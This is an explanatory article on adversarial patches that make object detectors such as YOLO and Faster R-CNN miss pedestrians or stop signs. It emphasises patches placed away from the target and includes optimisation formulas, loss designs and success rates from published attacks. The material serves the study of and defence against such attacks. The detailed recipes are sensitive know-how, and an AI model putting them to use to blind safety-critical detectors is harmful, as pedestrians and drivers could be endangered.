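# Adversarial patches that hide objects they do not cover

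## How object detectors find objects and how patches are optimised against them

An adversarial patch is a region of an image, printed or digital, whose pixels someone has optimised to make a vision model fail. The model is often an object detector, which outputs a box, a class and a confidence for each object it finds. In a hiding attack, the patch makes the detector miss an object. Most hiding patches sit on the object itself, for example on a pedestrian's shirt, and so replace some of the pixels that would have led to its detection. A non-overlapping patch sits elsewhere in the image and leaves the object's pixels unchanged. For example, a printed sign on the pavement could make a detector miss a pedestrian who is crossing the road several metres away, while it still detects the parked cars. The camera records her exactly as it would without the sign.

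Any answer has to run through the detector's arithmetic, because the sign and the pedestrian meet nowhere else.

### From pixels to boxes

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, the best-known one-stage detector and the easiest to follow. YOLO feeds the whole image to one convolutional network, a stack of layers that slide small filters across the image. The network outputs all bounding boxes (rectangles that mark an object's extent) and class probabilities together. It divides the image into a grid and assigns the detection of each object to the cell that contains the object's centre. For each cell, it predicts a few boxes, each with a centre, a width, a height and a confidence. In training, the target for the confidence is zero if the cell holds no object. Otherwise it is the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted box and the true one, which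 is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Multiplying a box's confidence by the probability of a class, such as "person", gives the box's score for that class.

That first version had a 7 × 7 grid with two boxes per cell, 98 in all. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) raised the number a hundredfold. YOLOv3, which many patch experiments have attacked, uses three grids, a coarse one for large objects and two finer ones for smaller objects. Each cell has three anchor boxes, which are template shapes found by clustering the boxes in the training data. For each anchor, the network outputs 85 numbers: four for position and size, one for objectness (the score for whether the box contains any object), and 80 class scores for the 80 classes of COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The first four numbers adjust the template. If the cell's corner is at $c_x$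 and the template has width $p_w$, the box's centre is at $b_x = \sigma(t_x) + c_x$ and its width is $b_w = p_w e^{t_w}$, where $t_x$ and $t_w$ are the network's outputs and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, which keeps the centre inside the cell.

For an image of 416 by 416 pixels the network reduces the resolution by factors of 32, 16 and 8. The grids then have 13, 26 and 52 cells a side, and the number of candidate boxes is

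$$(13^2 + 26^2 + 52^2) \times 3 = 10{,}647.$$

*Daedalus* (2019), a paper on attacks against the last step of detection, gives this total for YOLOv3, and *YOLO* (Limberg, Harter and colleagues, 2022) gives it for the later YOLOv4. The total depends on the image size. At 1024 by 1920 pixels, YOLOv3 produces 120,960 boxes, according to *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019).

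Nearly all of these boxes frame nothing of interest. The detector first discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold. It then removes duplicates through non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats with what remains. The pedestrian goes undetected if all the boxes that fit her fall below the threshold. There may be few such boxes. Limberg and colleagues found that at most four grid cells, and usually only one or two, responded to an object with high confidence. But when they shifted the image by a few pixels, a neighbouring cell responded instead. Spare boxes make the attack harder, because non-maximum suppression deletes them only while a higher-scoring box that overlaps them is still present. If the attacker pushes the best box below the threshold, the next best may appear in the output in its place.

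A two-stage detector such as *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) uses one small network to propose regions and a second to classify them. The proposal network slides over a map of features that earlier layers have computed from the image. At each of typically 2,400 positions, it scores nine anchors for objectness, which makes about 21,600 candidates. A few hundred of the best, 300 in the paper's main setting, go on to the classifier, which assigns each one a class and refines its box. A hiding attack can therefore either keep the pedestrian's region off the shortlist or make the classifier label it as background. Both networks use the same convolutional features, which come from a single pass over the full image, as in YOLO.

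### How far a pixel's influence reaches

The sign can affect the pedestrian's score because the detector processes the whole image in a single pass instead of cropping her out and scoring her in isolation. Each layer of the network combines the features at every position with those of its neighbours, so the score for her box also depends on her surroundings.

How much of an object's surroundings a detector can use depends on its receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a given output of the network. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives a small example in which an output depends on 3 × 3 pixels after one layer of 3 × 3 filters, 5 × 5 after two and 7 × 7 after three. Layers that also reduce the resolution widen the receptive field much faster, because each later step then spans more of the original pixels. Ren and colleagues report that the proposal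 network of Faster R-CNN, built on the common 16-layer network VGG-16, has a receptive field 228 pixels across. The original YOLO had no such limit because it ended in two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, so each box drew on features of the whole image. Redmon and colleagues found that it made less than half as many background errors (boxes around empty background) as Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN. They credited its larger context, the image content outside an object's box that the detector uses when it scores that object.

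A pixel outside an output's receptive field has no effect on that output, and the pixels inside it have very uneven effects. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed this by measuring how much an output changes when a given input pixel changes slightly. A pixel at the centre reaches the output along many paths through the layers, while one near the edge has only a few, so influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. In the paper's analysis, the width of this curve grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number, so a deeper network uses a smaller share of its receptive field. One test network, which labelled street scenes pixel by pixel, had a receptive field of 505 by 505 pixels. The region that mattered in practice was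 about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after it, about 7 per cent of the full area.

Detectors show the same concentration. Limberg and colleagues averaged maps of influence over 15 images with a person under a given cell of YOLOv4. The influence was strongest directly under the cell. It spread fairly wide for the outputs that set the box's position and size, and stayed closest to the centre for the confidence, which is the very number that a hiding attack has to lower. This is one reason why patches beside an object tend to be weaker than patches on it. (Some newer detectors contain attention layers, which connect distant parts of the image directly.)

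However, these maps record the response to slight changes in ordinary images, and a patch is a drastic change optimised for its effect, so the maps do not establish what a sign can do. Distance in pixels also differs from distance on the pavement, since the same gap between sign and pedestrian may span 400 pixels in a close view and 40 in a distant one.

### Measuring the damage

Researchers often report a patch's effect as a fall in average precision (AP), a score for one class that counts both misses and false detections. To compute it, they take all the detector's boxes for that class across a test set and sort them by confidence. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a labelled object reaches a set value, commonly 0.5, and no higher-ranked box has already claimed that object. At each point down the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share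 of labelled objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$,

$$\mathrm{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr,$$

and mAP is its mean over all classes. The required IoU matters a good deal. Redmon and Farhadi gave YOLOv3, on images of 608 by 608 pixels, a score of 57.9 when an IoU of 0.5 was enough, and 33.0 on COCO's own measure, which averages over requirements from 0.5 to 0.95.

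They also complained that mAP depends only on the order of the boxes within each class. This can make it misleading for hiding attacks. Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and the detector's ranked list runs correct, correct, false, correct. It misses the fourth pedestrian, and AP is about 0.69. If a patch halves every confidence, the order and AP stay the same (provided the evaluation keeps low-scoring boxes), but a car that ignores boxes below 0.5 may now miss every pedestrian. If a patch instead adds two confident false boxes at the top of the list, AP drops below 0.4, although the detector still finds the same three people. A fall in mAP is therefore weak evidence of hiding unless the paper also counts misses. Many papers do, by reporting an attack success rate (ASR), the share of objects or images on which the attack works, though each defines it differently.

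### Choosing the pixels

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, set out the optimisation that most later patches follow. Their target was an image classifier, which gives a whole picture one label. They defined an operation $A(p, x, l, t)$ that takes a patch $p$, applies a transformation $t$ such as a rotation or a change of size, and pastes the result into image $x$ at location $l$. The best patch is the one that makes a chosen wrong label $\hat{y}$ most probable on average:

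$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over random images, transformations and locations. For a detector the label gives way to a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that measures how far the output is from the truth $y$, and the general form becomes

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(A(p,x,l,t)),\, y)\big],$$

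where $f$ is the detector. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *DPATCH*, used an objective of this kind, with the true classes and the true boxes both in the loss. Other attacks choose a loss that looks only at the objectness of the boxes to be hidden. In this notation the difference between a patch on the pedestrian and a sign beside her lies entirely in $l$. A non-overlapping patch may only take locations at which it leaves her pixels alone.

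The usual way to solve such a problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). It presupposes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. The gradient tells, for every pixel of the patch, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the loss. PGD moves all the patch's pixels a small step in the helpful direction, returns any that have left the allowed range, and repeats:

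$$p^{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(p^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{p}\mathcal{L})\big),$$

with $\alpha$ as the step size. (The goal here is to raise the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer that has stuck.) The gradient travels from the pedestrian's scores back through the layers to the sign. If the sign lies outside the receptive field of every box that matters, the gradient is zero and PGD has nothing to follow.

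PGD became standard for a different kind of attack, which changes every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes this version, in which each step ends by bringing the image back to within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each example and suggested, based on the results, that a model that withstands PGD withstands any attack that relies on gradients alone. A patch is limited in area rather than by $\epsilon$, so its pixels may take any colour.

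The remaining operation, clipping, forces pixel values into the range that a real image can have, written here as 0 to 1. A program can process a pixel with the value 50, but no printer can produce one, so an attack that works only with such values cannot be carried out with a printed patch.

A printed sign also has to work from more than one viewpoint. Ordinary adversarial images often stop working after a slight rotation or a change of light. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, addressed this with expectation over transformation (EoT). At every gradient step they drew new random changes of angle, size, position, brightness and noise, and optimised the average result across them. Over 1,000 images, each tested under 1,000 random transformations, the classifier gave the attackers' chosen label 96.4 per cent of the time on average. They also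 printed a plastic turtle and a baseball with optimised surfaces. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59 of 100. A wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the object. These experiments tested classifiers, and they altered the objects being classified. A sign that stands apart from its target has to work across an even wider range of views, because the pedestrian moves as well as the camera.

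Averaging the objective over images $x$ makes the patch universal, so that one pattern works on many images, including images not used in the optimisation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, had already found faint patterns that mislead a classifier on most natural images, though such a pattern alters the whole picture. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes how to find one with PGD by averaging the loss over a few randomly chosen images at each step. Brown and colleagues also averaged over images to optimise a patch. In one demonstration, their classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. When they placed a printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. So a patch can override an object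 without covering it, at least when the model can give only one answer. Brown and colleagues did not expect this to carry over to detectors, where they wrote that the patch should be detected as a toaster and leave the rest of the image unaffected.

### Patches and backdoors

All these methods attack a trained model without changing its weights. The attacker changes only what is in front of the camera, which is why *PatchCleanser* (2021), a defence for classifiers, treats patches as test-time attacks. By contrast, a backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone embeds in the model, for instance by poisoning its training data, as described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme. The behaviour stays dormant in normal tests and activates when a particular trigger appears. The trigger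 can be a plain yellow square, because the model learned to respond to it during training. An adversarial patch needs optimisation because it has to exploit a weakness that training left by accident.

Some papers blur the distinction between adversarial patches and backdoor triggers by calling an adversarial patch a "trigger". The reference list of *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) also includes work on "universal adversarial triggers" for language models that nobody had tampered with. The difference is whether the attacker influenced the model's training, though some cases fall in between. Reese and colleagues found that models often acquire "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts learned from ordinary training data, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit these much as if someone had planted them.

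## What a patch gains by covering its target, and loses by staying outside it

The first attacks meant to hide objects from detectors put the pattern on the object itself, and for a while it was doubtful that even these could work. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested YOLO and Faster R-CNN on signs that other researchers had altered to fool a classifier, and both still detected the signs. The paper's explanation was that the classifier had received a neat crop of the sign, whereas a detector has to locate the sign itself and places its box imprecisely. A pattern would have to withstand changes of size, angle, light and box position all at once.

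### Stop signs and pedestrians

A year later, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, found patterns that did. Their target was YOLOv2, whose 19 × 19 grid with five boxes per cell gives 1,805 candidates. Their loss was the highest stop-sign probability among all of them:

$$J_d(x,y) = \max_{b} P_b(y \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the scene with the altered sign, and $P_b(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the detector assigns to class $y$ in candidate box $b$. Lowering the maximum eventually lowers all the boxes that matter, because as soon as one falls, the next highest takes its place in the loss. The full problem was

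$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\, TV(M_x \cdot \delta) + NPS + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, J_d\big(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta),\, y^*\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the sign's appearance, $T_i$ turns and shifts it to match the sign in scene $x_i$, and $y^*$ is the class "stop sign". The term $NPS$ penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. $TV$, for total variation, penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which made the attack weaker at a distance. The mask $M_x$ decides the placement. In one design it took in the whole octagon, so that a printed poster replaced the face of the sign. In the other it left only two horizontal bars, for two stickers.

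Eykholt and colleagues then filmed the signs, starting 30 feet (about 9 metres) away, and counted the frames in which a detector missed them. They optimised the patterns on YOLOv2 alone and ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN.

| Share of frames without a detection | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLOv2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
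| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

There is no matching count for an unaltered sign, and the Faster R-CNN program reported only detections above 80 per cent confidence, so some of these misses might have happened without any attack. Comparing the two designs is more informative. The stickers, which cover less of the sign than the poster, lost more of their effect outdoors and on the second detector. They did especially badly when the camera saw only part of the sign, because a sticker could then be out of view, while some of the poster's pattern was always visible.

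Stop signs all look alike, and people do not. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, set out to hide people with a square of printed cardboard, about 40 cm a side, held in front of the body. They ran YOLOv2 on a collection of pedestrian photographs called INRIA and took its detections as the true boxes. They pasted the patch at a fixed position in each box, with random changes of size, brightness and noise and a rotation of up to 20 degrees. Then they minimised

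$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}.$$

The first two terms again favour printable colours and smooth transitions, and $L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness in the image. At a confidence threshold of 0.4, this patch cut the detector's recall from 100 per cent to 26.46 per cent, while a patch of random noise left it at 87.14 per cent. Thys and colleagues also tried lowering the score for the class "person", which left recall at 77.58 per cent. That approach tended to make the detector label the person as something else. When they minimised the product of class score and objectness, one patch looked like a teddy bear, and the detector classified it as one. Attacking objectness was more effective for removing an object from the output altogether.

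### Overlapping patches today

Patches placed on the object have improved a good deal since. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined three losses, which target the confidence of the person boxes, how well those boxes fit the person, and the overlaps that non-maximum suppression relies on. On INRIA, patches optimised on the detector under attack reduced mAP from 100 to 0.89 on YOLOv2, 6.95 on the much newer YOLOv9 and 28.40 on Faster R-CNN. The starting value is 100 because the detector's own output on the clean images serves as the truth. In their tests, the 2019 method of Thys and colleagues reduced mAP to 5.66, 15.78 and 39.41 on the same detectors. They also printed their patch at 24 cm a side and reported high success rates, but with the camera no more than 1.5 metres away.

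A low mAP can overstate how many people a patch hides. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that a patch may split a person's box into several smaller ones, none of which overlaps the true box enough to count, or leave a single box around the upper body. Both lower the score, but a car using the detector would still brake. Cao and colleagues therefore count a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches the true one. By this measure, their patch had a success rate of 71.28 per cent on YOLOv2, where mAP had dropped to 12.83. The measure is still generous for images of groups, because an image counts as a success if even one person in it disappears.

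A patch's success also depends heavily on the attacker knowing the detector. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) built patches from coarse blocks of colour that keep their structure when the image shrinks. The best one reduced AP on YOLOv2 to 16.28, compared with 92.23 for random noise. On detectors not used in the optimisation, the same patch left AP at 33.91 for a small version of YOLOv5, 77.83 for the largest version and 71.11 for Faster R-CNN. In physical tests, they showed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, 2 to 9 metres from the camera. The effect generally faded with distance, though erratically. They also tried a physical version of the transfer test but found the results too weak to report. So even a patch that covers its target is dependable mainly at close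 range and against a detector whose weights the attacker has.

### The evidence that a patch leaves alone

An invented example shows how large that advantage can be. Suppose that a detector works out its confidence in a pedestrian's box by adding three numbers and passing the sum, called the logit, through the function $\sigma$, which maps it to between 0 and 1. The first number is −4, because most boxes are empty. The pedestrian's own pixels add 7, and her surroundings add 1:

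$$\sigma(-4 + 7 + 1) = \sigma(4) \approx 0.98.$$

A plain board that covers 60 per cent of her evidence reduces it from 7 to 2.8. The logit drops to −0.2 and the confidence to 0.45, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses her even though the board has no optimised pattern. A sign beside her leaves the 7 unchanged. To get below the same threshold, it has to push the context term from +1 to below −3, which means producing strong evidence against a pedestrian. Removing the helpful context would not be enough, because a context term of zero still gives a confidence of 0.95.

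Eykholt and colleagues give 0.25 as the default threshold for YOLOv2. At that threshold, the logit has to fall to about −1.1. The board then also needs enough adversarial content to lower the logit by another 0.9, and the sign needs to shift the context term by 5.1.

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, pasted either an optimised patch or a plain grey one over people in photographs, at the same place and size. On YOLOv2, AP for people was 63.6 on clean images, 48 with the grey patch and 10.7 with the optimised one. Covering alone accounts for 15.6 of the 52.9 points lost, or about 30 per cent. On one version of Faster R-CNN, the three values were 82.2, 50 and 23.5, so covering accounts for about 55 per cent of the loss. In a test on other kinds of object, grey patches on aeroplanes cut AP from 77.5 to 3.0, and a patch optimised on people lowered it by only one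 more point.

A patch that does not overlap its target loses all of the effect that comes from covering it. The size of that effect depends on the object, the size of the patch and the detector. The noise patch of Thys and colleagues, which also covered part of each person, reduced YOLOv2's recall by only 13 per cent.

The toy example adds the object's evidence and the context at the end, but a real detector mixes them in every layer. Between layers there are non-linear steps, the most common of which replaces every negative value with zero. If the sign pushes a unit that carries evidence of the pedestrian below zero, that unit stops contributing, and the 7 shrinks although none of her pixels have changed. If a unit is already far below zero, its output stays at zero and the push has no effect. The additive model explains why the outside task should usually be harder, but it does not predict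 how much harder.

### Influence over a distance

The model also leaves out the fact that, in a convolutional network, a sign's position usually affects how much it can change the context term. Luo and colleagues derived the reason by following how a signal spreads through the layers.

The simplest case is a one-dimensional network whose filters are three pixels wide, with all weights equal to one and no non-linear steps. After one layer, an output depends on three pixels with the weights 1, 1, 1. After two layers, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, and after three they are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. Each number counts the paths from a pixel to the output. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so after three layers the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. The ratio between the central pixel and the outermost one grows with each layer, and after ten layers it is 8,953 to 1 in one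 dimension.

These counts approach the bell curve described earlier. For $n$ layers with filters of width $k$, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}},$$

which comes to 2.6 pixels for ten layers of width three, although the receptive field extends ten pixels to each side. Luo and colleagues obtained a similar shape with random weights, and roughly the same one after adding non-linear steps.

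Real networks follow the derivation less neatly. In the same experiments, layers that reduce the resolution widened the influential region considerably, as did dilated filters, which skip over pixels to span a larger area. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, narrowed the region. Luo and colleagues did not test any object detectors, and their curve describes the influence of one pixel at a time. A patch combines the influence of thousands of pixels optimised for the same goal, so a large sign some way off may do more than a small one close by. The derivation does support a tendency for a patch of a given size to lose influence over the pedestrian's boxes as it moves away from her, until it lies outside their receptive fields and has none. It also suggests a testable prediction, that a detector that cannot use context should be much harder to attack from outside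 the target.

### Many boxes and a moving target

Every hiding attack has to deal with the spare boxes around an object. Wu and colleagues put their number at hundreds or thousands per object, and they wrote a loss that takes account of all of them:

$$L_{obj}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, I} \sum_i \max\{S_i(R_\theta(I,P)) + 1,\, 0\}^2.$$

$R_\theta(I,P)$ is image $I$ with the patch $P$ pasted onto it under a random transformation $\theta$, and $S_i$ is the raw score of box $i$, which is positive when the detector finds something there. Only boxes that score above −1 add to the loss, so the optimisation does not use the patch's limited capacity to push the other scores lower.

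An overlapping patch only has to suppress the boxes around itself, because each person in the image gets a separate copy, scaled to fit. A single outside patch meant to hide several people has to suppress the boxes around all of them, at different distances and in different directions. Suppose a sign hides any given pedestrian in 80 per cent of frames. If the four people in view disappeared independently, all four would be missing at once in only 41 per cent of frames. In reality their disappearances would not be independent, because the same sign acts on all four, but it can never hide all of them more often than it hides the person who is hardest to hide.

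Movement makes it harder still. A patch on someone's chest moves with the person and keeps roughly the same position in the bounding box, but even then it must be placed accurately. In the images where the patch of Thys and colleagues failed, it was not aligned with the centre of the person, where they had always placed it during optimisation. Similarly, Eykholt and colleagues' early patterns for whole signs stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the image. They thought this was probably because a detector draws on more context than a classifier does. They solved the problem by placing and rotating the sign at random throughout the optimisation.

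The distance between a pedestrian and a sign on the pavement changes with each step she takes, and often the direction does too. If she walks towards the camera, she grows in the image while the sign stays the same size. The attacker can average over all these arrangements and accept a weaker effect in each, or optimise for a few of them and succeed only when she passes a certain spot.

### A sticker on the lens

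In 2021 Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, in *The Translucent Patch*, took the patch off the object and put it on the camera. They printed eight blurry, coloured ovals on transparent paper and stuck it to the lens. Each pixel of the resulting image is a blend,

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\gamma,$$

of the original colour $x$ and the sticker's colour $\gamma$, with an opacity $\alpha$ of at most 0.4 in the main experiments. They optimised the positions, sizes, shapes and colours of the ovals. Their loss rewarded low confidence for stop signs and badly placed stop-sign boxes, and it penalised any change in the confidence of other classes and any unprintable colour.

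In digital tests on YOLOv5, AP for stop signs fell from 95.17 to 52.7, while AP for the other classes stayed at 82.69. The physical test used a camera with the sticker attached, pointed at a computer screen playing driving videos. The detector missed 42.27 per cent of the stop signs and 21.54 per cent of the other objects. With a sticker of random ovals, it missed 20.57 per cent of the stop signs and 19.27 per cent of the other objects, so about half of the effect on stop signs needed no optimisation. In most scenes the detector eventually found the sign, but so late that a car would have little time to react.

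This is a border case because nobody touches the stop sign, but the sticker can cover it in the image. Where an oval overlaps the sign, it supplies up to 40 per cent of the colour of the sign's pixels. The ovals stay in the same place in the image while the sign moves across it as the car approaches, so the sticker can overlap the sign in one frame and miss it in the next. The experiment shows that an attacker can hide an object without access to it, but because the published rates pool all these frames, it does not show how much of the effect came through context. An adversarial sign beside the road would have to work entirely through context.

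### Where the patch is and what it has to hide

The attacks described so far differ in both goal and placement, and the effects of the two are easy to confuse. The table gives examples for eight of the nine combinations.

| Placement | Hide one object | Hide one class | Hide everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | A poster over one stop sign | A design that hides anyone who carries a copy | A copy on every object in view |
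| On the lens | (no example above) | Translucent ovals tuned to stop signs | A plain coloured sheet |
| Outside the object | A sign that hides one pedestrian among several | A sign that hides pedestrians but not cars | One patch anywhere in the image that hides all objects |

*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes a patch that can go anywhere in an image and makes the detector miss every object. If such a patch does worse than a poster on a stop sign, the cause may be its placement or the need to hide many objects instead of one. An experiment to isolate the effect of placement would move only the patch and keep the goal, detector, patch size and measure of success the same.

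Hiding every object requires influence over the whole image, but the attacker does not have to keep anything detectable. Zolfi and colleagues also tried placing a plain, unoptimised red sheet over the lens, and the detector missed 93.3 per cent of the stop signs and 82.7 per cent of the other objects. Their optimised ovals hid less than half as many stop signs but left nearly 80 per cent of the other objects detectable. The comparison is not a fair one, because the sheet tints the entire image, but it illustrates how much harder it is to hide a target while sparing other objects. A sign on the pavement may be close enough to influence only the pedestrian, yet a pattern that lowers her score will tend to lower the scores of the parked cars too, unless the optimisation counteracts this.

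Placing the patch outside its target has mostly practical advantages for the attacker. As Zolfi and colleagues point out, a patch on an object requires access to that object, and each further object needs its own patch. The cardboard square of 2019 depends on a person who wants to go undetected and will hold it up. A sign on the pavement works on people who don't know about it, and one sign could hide everyone who walks past. Bagley and colleagues found that even good worn patches remain sensitive to the wearer's pose, light and viewing angle. A sign stays flat and rigid, so it at least avoids the problem of pose.

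## DPatch and the Lee–Kolter attack, 2018 to 2019

The idea that one patch could hide objects anywhere in an image comes from two short workshop papers. In the first, Liu and colleagues put a small square, called DPatch, in the corner of each test image and reported that two detectors then found almost nothing. A year later, Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, objected that DPatch contained pixel values that no real image can have. They changed the loss and made a printable version. Both papers measured success mainly by mAP, and neither ensured that the patch didn't overlap its targets, so their very low scores are weaker evidence about non-overlapping patches than they look.

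### Why a classifier's sticker fails on a detector

Liu and colleagues started from the toaster sticker of Brown and colleagues, which fooled image classifiers. Brown and colleagues had tested their patches digitally by pasting them at random places on photographs, 400 for each patch size, with a picture of a real toaster as a control. Classifiers labeled the photographs "toaster" far more often with the patches than with the picture. Brown and colleagues thought this happened because a classifier trained to give each photograph one label learns to detect the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object.

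When Liu and colleagues added the toaster patch to an image, Faster R-CNN still recognised every object. They attributed this to the roughly 20,000 regions that Faster R-CNN generates, which they argued were far more than the original kind of patch could affect. A detector also has to locate each object before it can name it. They concluded that a patch must attack the positions and classes of the boxes at the same time.

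The task is easier than the figure of 20,000 suggests, because a patch can hide a pedestrian by defeating only the boxes that fit her. Brown and colleagues also did not use a detector in their optimisation, so the sticker may have failed only because a pattern tuned to one kind of model does not work on another.

Another attack, described in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2018), did keep its changes off the objects, altering only a few small rectangles of background. The attack computed these changes separately for each image, and they were too faint for a person to notice. Across 13 detectors, mAP fell by about 42 per cent on average, while random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. YOLOv3's mAP fell from 49.0 to 33.3, but only to 39.5 without the part of the loss that rewarded false detections. The attack weakened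 as the rectangles moved away from the objects, and it was much stronger on small objects than on large ones. The attacker has to edit each image digitally, so a printed sign could not do the same.

### The patch as the only true object

Liu and colleagues give a formula in which an untargeted patch, meant only to disable the detector, maximises the loss on the true classes and boxes, but they trained their patches differently. They pasted the patch, by default 40 by 40 pixels, into the top left corner of every image and replaced the image's real labels with a single false one, consisting of a box with the patch's position and size, plus a class. A targeted patch used a class such as "tv" or "cow", while an untargeted patch used 0, which conventionally stands for background in Faster R-CNN. They then kept the detector's weights fixed and adjusted the patch's pixels to make the detector's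 output match the false label as closely as possible.

Training a patch with labels that mark it as the only object can hide other objects, because a detector's loss penalises boxes where the labels show nothing as well as missed objects. Every box around a pedestrian then counts as a mistake, so the loss is lowest when the detector finds the patch with high confidence and reports nothing else.

For Faster R-CNN, Liu and colleagues wanted the patch to become the only valid region of interest, meaning the only candidate that gets past the first stage. In principle, a patch could do this without lowering the pedestrian's own score, if enough boxes around the patch scored higher and filled the shortlist. YOLO has no shortlist, so a confident box in the corner of the image doesn't remove the pedestrian's box, and a patch has to lower the pedestrian's score to hide her.

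To check how the attack works, the DPatch paper maps how often regions of interest fell on each part of the image. With the patch, the regions gathered in the corner where it was placed, whereas without it they were spread over the whole image. The maps confirm that the patch attracts regions of interest. They are weaker evidence that objects elsewhere lost theirs, because the relative frequencies would change in the same way if the patch only added many new regions.

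### Scores near zero on Pascal VOC

Liu and colleagues tested the patches on Pascal VOC 2007, an image collection with 20 labelled classes. The last column of the table gives the result when they optimised the patch on the other detector.

| mAP | No patch | Untargeted patch | Targeted patch | Patch from the other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 75.10 | 2.90 | 0.98 | 1.72 |
| YOLO | 65.70 | 0.00 as printed, 3.4 from the class scores | 1.85 | 0.02 |

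The zero printed for YOLO in the DPatch paper is a mistake. The scores for the 20 classes in the same row total 67.9, which averages to 3.4, and Lee and Kolter also cite 3.4 as DPatch's result. The DPatch paper's text also gives 0 for the untargeted patch on Faster R-CNN, but its table gives 2.90.

Seven of YOLO's 20 classes have the same score, 9.10, which is probably one eleventh written as a rounded percentage. The usual scoring for Pascal VOC 2007 averages precision at eleven levels of recall, and a class gets one eleventh if its top-ranked box is correct but the detector finds fewer than a tenth of the objects. If that is the reason, YOLO lost most of the objects in these classes, and added false boxes alone don't explain the low scores.

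Some of the other results are hard to reconcile with the way influence fades across an image. Liu and colleagues enlarged a "cow" patch from 20 to 80 pixels a side, sixteen times the area, and mAP on Faster R-CNN fell only from 0.38 to 0.29. With a "bike" patch, mAP was 25.14 when the patch was in a fixed corner and 25.51 when it was placed at random. They concluded that location makes no difference, because a detector processes the entire image before it settles on any region, but that does not give every pixel equal influence.

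The target class made a large difference. After equally long training, "cow" and "tv" patches brought Faster R-CNN's mAP below 1, while "bike" left it at 24.72 and "boat" at 33.50. The patch optimised on Faster R-CNN also damaged YOLO more than either of the patches optimised on YOLO itself. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that DPatch works as a black-box attack, in which the attacker knows nothing about the detector. However, patches usually lose much of their strength on a new detector, so this result is odd. A patch optimised on COCO images was weaker on the Pascal VOC detectors, leaving mAP at 28.00 for Faster R-CNN and 24.34 for YOLO.

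### Pixels outside the possible range

Lee and Kolter pointed out that the DPatch method never clips the patch, so its pixel values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The first layer of a network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so a pixel with the value 100 has a hundred times the effect of one at full brightness. That could offset a hundredfold loss of influence over distance.

A small square of extreme values might therefore disrupt a detector from any position and at almost any size. It might also disrupt a detector it was not optimised against, since the damage would depend less on the exact pattern. This would explain DPatch's oddest results, although Liu and colleagues do not report their patches' pixel values. Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues repeated both attacks with clipping in *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* (2022),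 partly to keep the optimisation from producing infinite values.

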